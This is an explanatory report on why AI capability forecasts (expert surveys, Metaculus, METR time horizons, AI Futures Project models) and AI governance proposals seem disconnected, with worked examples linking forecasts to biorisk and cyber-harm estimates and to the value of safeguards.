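# Capability forecasts and AI governance proposals: why they seem disconnected, and what links them

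## What do capability forecasts predict, and what do governance proposals ask for?

A capability forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, with a date or probability attached, for example "AI has an even chance of doing all of a software engineer's work by 2030". A governance proposal is a plan for a law, standard, agreement, institution or company commitment that would steer how people develop or use AI, such as a duty to let outside testers examine a model before its release. Survey teams, forecasting websites and small research groups produce most of the forecasts. Lawyers, officials, think tanks, campaigners and AI companies write most of the proposals.

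One would expect governance proposals to rely on capability forecasts, since whether a country needs a new agency by next year or can take ten years to set one up depends a good deal on what AI will do in the meantime. This section describes what the forecasts and proposals contain, to help show whether the proposals do rely on forecasts and how they could.

Much of the forecasting concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. The "roughly" matters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions of AGI and its close relatives. One asks for the cognitive range of a well-educated adult; another asks for a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution. (Language models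 drafted most of that review, and its human authors checked and revised the text.)

### Four ways of forecasting

The simplest forecasting method is to ask researchers. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed them since 2016. Its latest survey went out in December 2024 to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. They estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news account of the survey. When the question was instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts does not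 claim to know the cause. It also thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. AI Impacts released the results only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

Forecasting platforms let anyone enter a probability and update it as news arrives. Sarma and colleagues report that the community's median date for AGI on Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on questions that close within months, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to a question that may stay open for decades. Its AGI question also needs criteria that a judge could check, and such criteria tend to be narrower and easier to meet than the broad idea of AGI, which probably makes the forecast date earlier.

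Trend extrapolation projects past measurements forward. The measurement that forecasters cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures how long software tasks take a skilled person, then has AI models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In December 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which means the model has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours. The model's own running time may be different. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable, and horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter.

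The horizon has grown exponentially, and everything then hangs on the doubling time. METR put it at about seven months over 2019–2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the part of 2025 that had passed by August. Later readings, in 2026, come to about four months. If H₀ is today's horizon and d the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is

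H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

A one-hour time horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years if it doubled every seven months, and to 64 hours, more than a week and a half of work, if it doubled every four. The trend is also reaching the limit of what can be measured by METR, which calls values above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set contains too few longer tasks.

Explicit models also specify the process that is supposed to produce the trend. An influential early model, built by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, used estimates based on the human brain for how much computation developers would need, and forecast when they could afford it. Its median was around 2050, and later runs with newer data gave dates centred on about 2030. A current model from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its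 human software engineers than give up AI for software work. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that point as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030.

By August the dates had become slightly earlier, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had added a simple version of the model that anyone can work through by hand. It needs three numbers: how much AI speeds up programmers now (u), how much it would speed them up at the milestone (U), and how long the quantity u − 1 takes to double (d). The waiting time is then

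d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 now, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the milestone would then take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. If the present speed-up is instead 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, and the other two numbers stay the same, the wait becomes 44 months and the date spring 2030. The model is useful for identifying exactly which number to argue about, but the evidence for the inputs is thin. Some of it comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and the AI Futures Project suspects that those estimates are too high.

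### Why the dates lie so far apart

The most careful recent survey of opinion gives a much later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a standing panel made in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in each mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The median year among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

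The 2050 figure is conditional on arrival this century, which is easy to leave out when quoting it. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, and the chance of arrival by 2050 given that is 50%, then the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%. This is approximate because medians taken across a panel do not multiply exactly. Without the condition, the median year would fall somewhat after 2050.

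*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the earliest dates. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The milestone is defined as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The forecast was a response to METR's report on an investigation inside Anthropic, which said that AI progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI itself. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by the start of 2029.

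That is a big change in under three months, and it may reflect strong new evidence. But even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of the size the group now infers, so the model had missed something. The group also wrote that it had published quickly and might have made errors. Outsiders cannot check all of the underlying evidence, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely and also thinks that time is short, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

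| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Same survey | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus, via Sarma and colleagues | early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own criteria | about 2033 |
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
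| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Much of the disagreement over dates comes from the differing definitions in the third column. A person could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, fifteen years later. Definitions also matter for claims that AGI is near or already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The pollsters had defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The poll is too small to reveal much about the profession, but it does show that some people set a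 low bar for AGI.

Readers can also mistake a forecast's most likely year for its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took that year for their median. They added a note in November 2025 to clarify that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as nearly all of these do.

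Some of the disagreement is real, however. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a milestone, a model and most of their evidence, yet their April forecasts were still two years apart. The experts who took the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, in line with the old trend. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One data point doesn't settle which trend is right, but it is evidence against the slower one. For the years to 2030, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, consider it plausible that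 progress slows or stalls, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. People disagree about whether forecasts this wide can guide policy at all.

### What governance proposals ask for

Governance proposals are harder to compare than forecasts because they differ in kind and rarely include dates. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts them by whether they use existing laws and institutions or create new ones. It notes that researchers have done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. Most proposals fall into a few categories.

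- Transparency and reporting duties would make developers publish how they test and secure their models, and tell a regulator when something goes badly wrong.
- Testing and audit rules would have developers or outside examiners check a model for dangerous abilities, and have auditors check that the company did what it promised.
- Thresholds attach duties to a line. Once a model's measured abilities, or the amount of computation that went into training it, cross that line, certain safeguards fall due.
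- Limits on compute (the computing power that developers need to train and run AI) would cap how much of it a developer may use, or control who can buy the most advanced chips.
- International agreements would commit states to shared limits, to inspections or to warning one another of incidents. Some would pause frontier development altogether.
- New public bodies would do the work that the other measures create: license developers, test models, or carry out research that no company has a reason to pay for.
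- Defences in society at large leave the AI alone and prepare everyone else, for example by repairing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or retraining workers.

Companies have adopted parts of this list on their own. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks are policies on how a developer will test its strongest models and which safeguards it will apply depending on the results. Most such efforts were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law. Occasionally the same people write both a forecast and a proposal. The November post that forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

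### The steps from a capability to a decision

Suppose a government accepts a forecast that, by 2028, AI will be able to find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. It would still have to settle several other questions before it could decide what to do.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First a capability appears, probably inside the company that built the model. Then people gain access to the model and use it, which may take weeks or years. Later, society feels the effects. They warn against assuming that the gaps between stages will be as long as they were in the past. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Because there are gaps between the stages, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major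 effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Using a capability can cause harm, benefit, or both. A model that breaks into a hospital's network could have found the vulnerability for the hospital's own engineers first, so the forecast alone doesn't show whether the effect will be good or bad. Next, a measure has to change that outcome. A reporting duty might help the government learn about the capability sooner without stopping any attacks, while a programme to repair old software might stop many attacks without changing the model. Finally, the measure takes time to put in place. Legislators have to pass the law, an agency has to hire people who understand the subject, and engineers have to make the repairs. If this takes three years and the capability is forecast to arrive in two, the government needed to start a year ago or needs a different measure.

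A capability forecast covers the first of these steps, and a governance proposal covers the last two. Each later question about connecting forecasts to proposals concerns one of the steps. For example, one question is how likely harm is once people have the capability, and another is whether a safeguard can be working in time.

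## Why do the two discussions seem disconnected?

Getting from a capability forecast to a governance decision involves questions about access, harm and remedies. Forecasters and people who write governance proposals can both do good work without answering them. Several habits and rules keep the two discussions separate, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### A forecast doesn't show what an action would change

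Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast doesn't show how their decisions affect the outcome. Their example is a forecast that some event has a 20% chance of happening. An official who hears this forecast learns little about whether a particular measure would lower that chance.

Some arithmetic shows how little. Suppose the event is a large AI-assisted cyberattack, the measure is a programme to repair old software, and the forecaster thinks the government is as likely as not to fund it. The 20% is then an average over two cases:

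P(attack) = 0.5 × P(attack | programme) + 0.5 × P(attack | no programme).

A published risk of 20% could be an average of 5% with the programme and 35% without it, or the risk could be 20% either way. The programme is very valuable in the first case and useless against this attack in the second, but readers couldn't tell the two cases apart even if the average were more accurate. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a capability would develop under different investment or diplomatic choices.

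Two people could accept the same forecast and still act differently. An official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against innovation differently, and the head of an AI company and a research funder may face different limits on how quickly they can act.

This account of why forecasts go unused is plausible, but Sarma and colleagues cite no source when they claim that forecasts are underused. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, agree that predictions about advanced AI stay underused, but they argue that this is because nobody turns them into a statement of what a government must be able to do. Each group's diagnosis matches the remedy it proposes, so neither should count as an independent finding.

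Another, simpler explanation is that officials don't trust the forecasts. The RAND review cites an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. The review itself rates specific timeline predictions as a weak signal, well below trends in computing power and investment. Officials may therefore be sensible not to base a budget on a single predicted year.

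### One word, several targets

A proposal may respond to the first appearance of a capability, to its wide use or to its effects on society. A rule on securing a dangerous model has to work as soon as the model exists, even if the company never sells it. A retraining programme responds to job losses, which would come later, if at all. Both proposals could be described as preparing for "AGI by 2030", but the date would refer to when the model first exists in one and to when people start losing jobs in the other.

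People's recommendations seem to depend on which target they have in mind. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. Nobody seems to have counted how many published proposals state their target, so the complaint that few do is based on reading the proposals rather than on data.

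*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, gives a combined forecast of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues report a date of 2116 from the same survey for the full automation of labour. They take full automation to require economic deployment as well as capability. On that reading, the 69-year gap would be an estimate of how long deployment takes.

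Language models drafted most of the RAND text, so its figures are worth checking at the source. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does give 2047, and it reports that the two dates had moved earlier by 13 and 48 years since 2022, which fits the RAND figures. RAND's interpretation is less well supported, because the survey dates tasks, occupations and general human-level performance by when they become feasible, and an occupation can be feasible to automate long before any employer automates it. In one passage, the RAND review also gives the 2047 milestone a weaker definition from an older survey, in which machines can do most professions as well as a typical person.

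So the 69-year gap probably doesn't measure deployment. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already found a similar pattern. The 352 researchers surveyed put full automation of labour much later than machines that beat people at every task, with a 50% chance only after 122 years. The gap between the two answers was 104 years in the 2022 survey, 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024. Much of it may come from the wording of the questions. It still creates a problem for policy, because an advocate who wants to cite "the experts" can choose between two dates decades apart from the same survey.

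### What official planning leaves out

Many governments keep a list of serious risks, ranked by likelihood and impact. Britain's list is based on its National Security Risk Assessment, which, according to Mengesha and colleagues, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Their sources are a 2018 journal article and a 2021 House of Lords report, so officials may have changed the rules since.

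Some forecasts put the likelihood of severe harm from AI far above the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 10,000 over a decade. The likelihood limit would therefore exclude AI only if the assessors rejected those forecasts, whereas the two-year limit would exclude many AI risks even if they accepted them. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters in the field, gave mid-2028 as his median for an automated coder. A risk that arises only once such a system exists would have fallen just outside the two-year window, although he thought the system had an even chance of existing by mid-2028. By the time the risk qualified for the list, the government would have at most two years left to prepare, which is less time than many laws take.

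Listing a risk on a register doesn't guarantee useful preparation. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain had not prepared for a disease that, like COVID-19, spreads through people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues judge that this made the response ineffective.

British planners do consider AI. The register treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure that makes other problems worse. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds. The government also tests its general ability to respond to emergencies, and did so in 2026 across 23 response capabilities. But on this account, no official has to plan for a sudden AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the scenarios for not working out what the state would have to do in each world. They chose Britain because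 they consider its AI policy the most advanced, so their findings may not apply to other countries.

### Wanted, but thought unlikely

People who write governance proposals usually hope a government will adopt them, so they have a reason to ask for what ministers might accept. That need not change when a forecast does. If a treaty looks hopeless in Brussels this year, it will probably still look hopeless after a forecaster moves their median estimate from 2035 to 2031.

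The best evidence on how experts see this comes from Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*. They ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that tries to bring out disagreements over policy, whereas an ordinary Delphi study steers experts towards consensus. They invited 203 people with experience of European digital policy. Twenty-two answered the first round in April and May 2024, and 19 answered the second in May and June, for a total of 29 different people. Most worked at universities, think tanks, campaign groups or EU institutions, and three came from industry.

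In the first round, respondents rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for how desirable each outcome was and once for how probable. Six of the statements describe outcomes that many advocates of regulation want.

| Outcome | Desirability (mean) | Probability (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for EU citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
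| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe safety restrictions on ever larger and more capable models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |

The two outcomes that respondents wanted most also show the widest gap between desire and expectation. This "desirability-probability gap" is one of the two main findings that Ojanen and colleagues draw from the survey. The gap is real but easy to overstate. A score of 3 means neutral, so respondents rated global governance as about as likely as not. Of the respondents, 28% thought it likely or very likely, 36% were neutral and 37% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Of the six outcomes, they thought severe restrictions on large models least probable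 and also wanted them least. The survey also had only 22 respondents, few of them from industry, so it can't represent European expert opinion as a whole.

The study also doesn't show that authors drop the proposals they consider hopeless. The closest evidence comes from a question that required respondents to rank five priorities. Citizen participation came last, and Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may explain this. But the five priorities were nearly tied, with summed ranks from 59 to 66.

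In a forecast of a kind, 81% of the survey's respondents said AI was likely or very likely to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. But none of the eight statements mentions a particular capability, so the results can't show whether people who expected faster progress also wanted different measures. That comparison would have meant little with so few respondents, but it would be possible with a larger survey.

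### Are these two separate worlds?

The gap may be partly due to two groups of people not reading each other's work, and some evidence supports this. Sarma and colleagues found the forecasting literature mostly on blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms, and rarely in academic journals. They describe the field as dominated by computer scientists. Ojanen and colleagues questioned a different group about governance: policymakers, scholars of law, ethics and governance, staff of campaign groups and think tanks, and a few people from industry. *Advanced AI Governance* lists research on timelines under work that clarifies the problem and policy proposals under "prescriptive" work, and hundreds of other topics separate the two in the review.

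But the same review counts forecasting as a core aim of the governance field, which suggests a division of labour within one community more than a split between two. Some people, such as the members of the AI Futures Project, publish both forecasts and proposals. Forecasters have also long had policy in mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey of machine-learning researchers in late 2019, starts from the idea that forecasts could improve policy, but the survey mostly collected dates, including an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

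Incentives may help explain the disconnect, though this is mostly an impression. Forecasting platforms reward people for correctly answering questions that a judge can settle, and "will a model pass this test by June?" is much easier to settle than "would a licensing law prevent an attack?". The companies that invest most in AI often make the boldest claims about its arrival, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so a campaigner who distrusts those companies may not want to build a case on their dates. An author may also worry that a law justified by a forecast for 2027 will look foolish in 2028. These motives are all believable, but none of the works discussed here tests whether they influence what people write.

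### Which proposals need a forecast?

Some governance proposals don't need a capability forecast, so ignoring forecasts isn't a flaw in them. For example, a government benefits from employing people who understand AI whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2050. Sarma and colleagues list such expertise among the investments worth making under most timelines. The respondents in the European study also favored a measure that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. When Ojanen and colleagues asked them what would keep the EU's AI rules fit for new technology, they gave enforcement resources the highest score, 4.44 out of 5. A technology-neutral definition of AI got 3.61, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, got 3.39.

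Sarma and colleagues concede, however, that under the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations they recommend would come too late. A team of experts is of little use if it isn't ready before the decisive events, and the money spent on it might have done more good elsewhere. So a proposal to build expertise does depend on a forecast, though only on the weak one that there will be a few years in which to use it, and its author could state that forecast in a sentence.

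The complaint has more force against a proposal that depends heavily on a forecast and doesn't reveal which. A reader can look for such cases with four questions:

1. Which capability does the proposal respond to?
2. Which harm would it prevent or reduce?
3. By when does the measure have to work?
4. What forecast would change the proposal?

An author can answer the question about timing without naming a year. "Any time in the next thirty years" is a good answer if the author can defend it. The question about what would change the proposal is the hardest, because the author has to describe a future in which the proposal is wrong or badly timed.

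One proposal that passes is Sarma and colleagues' call for governments to test the strongest models for security risks before release. One capability they name is helping someone design a dangerous pathogen, which could lead to a biological attack. They would plan on the shorter of the plausible timelines, since they think building the tests too early would do much less harm than not having them when they are needed. They also name developments that should lead planners to reconsider any assumption of slow progress, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. This last answer is the weakest, because those developments concern software and AI research rather than biology, and none of them would lead the group to postpone or drop the tests. Still, the reasoning is clear enough for a critic to dispute.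 A critic could accept that a model knows a lot about pathogens but reply that laboratory skills and materials remain the real obstacle, which would make the tests less urgent.

The top-rated outcome in the European study is that robust instruments of global AI governance are set up through treaties or international bodies by the end of the decade. This statement includes no capability or harm, and its only date is the deadline for the treaties, which isn't tied to what AI will be able to do by then. A reader therefore can't tell whether it should matter if AGI is likely in 2028 or not before 2060. Ojanen and colleagues wrote it as a survey statement to draw out opinions, not as a finished plan, but a similar sentence could appear in a campaign leaflet or a summit declaration and would have the same defect there.

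The defect is easy to repair. Suppose a proposal called for governments to agree by 2028 to warn one another within days when a model can find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. Hospitals and power companies could then repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. If forecasters changed their estimate for that capability from 2028 to 2027, a treaty would probably come too late, and a few governments would have to settle for an informal arrangement. If they changed it to 2040, negotiators would have time to hold out for inspections as well.

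## How can a predicted capability be turned into an estimate of harm, and of what a policy would change?

A capability forecast doesn't show how much harm would follow or how much of it a policy could prevent. Forecasters can estimate both in two main ways. They can ask people for conditional forecasts, such as the probability of an epidemic if a capability appears or if a government adopts a safeguard. Or they can build a model that splits the harm into steps and estimate how AI changes each step. Researchers have tried the first method most thoroughly on epidemics and the second on cybercrime.

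### One epidemic, forecast under several conditions

For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, first without any conditions and then for 13 hypothetical situations, each with a different capability in large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

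The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. If the risk stayed the same every year, 0.3% would mean one such epidemic about every 330 years, and 1.5% would mean one about every 67 years. The generalists gave similar answers.

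Respondents also forecast when AI would reach that score, and the median answer was after 2030. Williams and colleagues then ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that score by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that had scheduled its safeguards by the forecast date would have been at least five years late.

The mistake about the date doesn't make the conditional forecast wrong. "If AI can do this, the risk is 1.5%" could be right whether AI gets there in 2025 or 2035, so officials who distrust predicted dates can still use it. But the estimate could be wrong for other reasons, and people who misjudge how fast AI improves may also misjudge the effects of that improvement.

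### What would the safeguards save?

To estimate the effect of a policy, the study added another condition. When respondents imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% when safeguards were added to the scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes these safeguards as a package. Developers of the strongest models would have to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protect the models against prompts designed to get around their restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders.

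Suppose the capability has probability p of existing in 2028, and take 0.3% as the risk without it. The expected risk is then

p × 1.25% + (1 − p) × 0.3%.

With the safeguards, 0.4% replaces 1.25%. If they make no difference when the capability is absent, they save p × 0.85 percentage points.

| Chance of the capability (p) | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Saving, in percentage points |
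|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.06% | 0.38% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.49% | 0.32% | 0.17 |

The better-known 1.5% applies to the test score, while the 0.4% applies to the scenario in which non-experts can make a virus. Subtracting the 0.4% from the 1.5% would therefore overstate the benefit by nearly a third, giving reductions of 0.88 and 0.22 points.

Since the epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, a reduction of 0.68 points means at least 680 fewer expected deaths a year, and 0.17 points means at least 170. A government can also calculate how high p must be to justify the package. If it would accept the cost to prevent 340 expected deaths a year, the package is worth adopting once p exceeds 40%. Two advisers who put p at 60% and 90% would both favor adopting it, so they wouldn't need to settle their disagreement to make this decision.

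This calculation rests on several assumptions. Screening DNA orders would probably catch some people who never used AI, so the package may reduce harm even without the capability. The 0.4% is for the whole package, so a government that adopted only the screening shouldn't expect the same reduction. Screening is also much easier to require than private weights from every leading developer in the world.

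The formula also counts a small part of the risk twice, because the 0.3% is the respondents' forecast without conditions and already includes whatever chance they gave to the capability. If they gave the capability a 5% chance, the risk without it would be 0.25%. Using that figure would change both middle columns in the table but not the saving.

A more serious problem is that the figures are medians, and the median answers to two questions may come from different people. For example, three hypothetical experts might think safeguards would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 1.2%, and from 5% to 0.2%. The median risks are 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, exactly as in the study, which suggests a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. But the median of the three experts' individual reductions is only 0.1 points. Calculating each person's reduction first and then summarising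 the results avoids this problem. Combining medians may also explain the study's odd finding that a high test score goes with a slightly greater risk (1.5%) than half of non-experts being able to make a virus (1.25%).

### The forecast meets a laboratory trial

A model can do well on questions about laboratory work without being much help to a beginner at the bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much models help beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.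 Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The available models included o3, which had matched leading virologists on the written test that spring.

The trial had nine successes in total, too few to show that AI was useless. The confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis they added afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People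 with AI also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

So there was probably some benefit, but it was much smaller than one would expect from the test scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Heavier AI use didn't predict success on the only task with enough successes to check.

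The trial is weak evidence about the worst case. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but the participants had only eight weeks and used models that are now more than a year old. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. But the researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so a funder had little opportunity to influence the result.

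The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the actual results.

| Who predicted | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
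| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected AI to help far more than it did. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, perhaps because virologists find it hard to remember how little they once knew. But the groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

In the 2025 study, forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but here they expected too much from it in a laboratory. An official can't correct for both errors by assuming that experts always underestimate AI or always overestimate it, because the size and direction of the error depend on which link in the chain the question is about.

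### How far did the forecasts move?

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that leads to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

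A small change seems reasonable, since novices with chatbots are only one of the ways such an outbreak could begin. The respondents also said how other results would change their forecasts. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people succeed with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast for the outbreak would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 study found for a similar condition. They didn't expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

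A minister could use such answers to decide in advance which trial result would justify a new law, but a comparison with the 2025 study gives reason for caution. The experts in that study forecast a risk of 1.5% if AI reached a certain test score, and o3 had reached it at least four months before Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025. If people had updated as those experts said the evidence warranted, the new survey's starting estimate should have been near 1.5%. Before anyone had seen the trial's results, the estimate was 0.3%, even though the new survey's definition of the outbreak was, if anything, slightly broader.

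The respondents weren't the same people, and some may not have heard about o3's score. A test result may also seem less alarming once it has happened without visible consequences than it did as a hypothesis. Whatever the reason, people don't necessarily believe a conditional forecast once its condition is met. Institutes could check this for little money by surveying the same respondents again each time a condition is met.

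### Splitting an attack into steps

Someone who says that the risk is 1.5% may have thought about laboratories, police work and motives, or may have picked a number that felt right. With a quantitative risk model, the forecaster estimates each factor separately, so readers can see the reasoning.

SaferAI, a research group that works on AI risk management, has built nine such models for cyberattacks. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked a single benchmark, or standard test, to a single part of a model. In the full version, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage per year from one type of attack as

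number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the damage more than doubles, to about $41 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert whose estimate of every factor is 20% too high will report about double the true damage.

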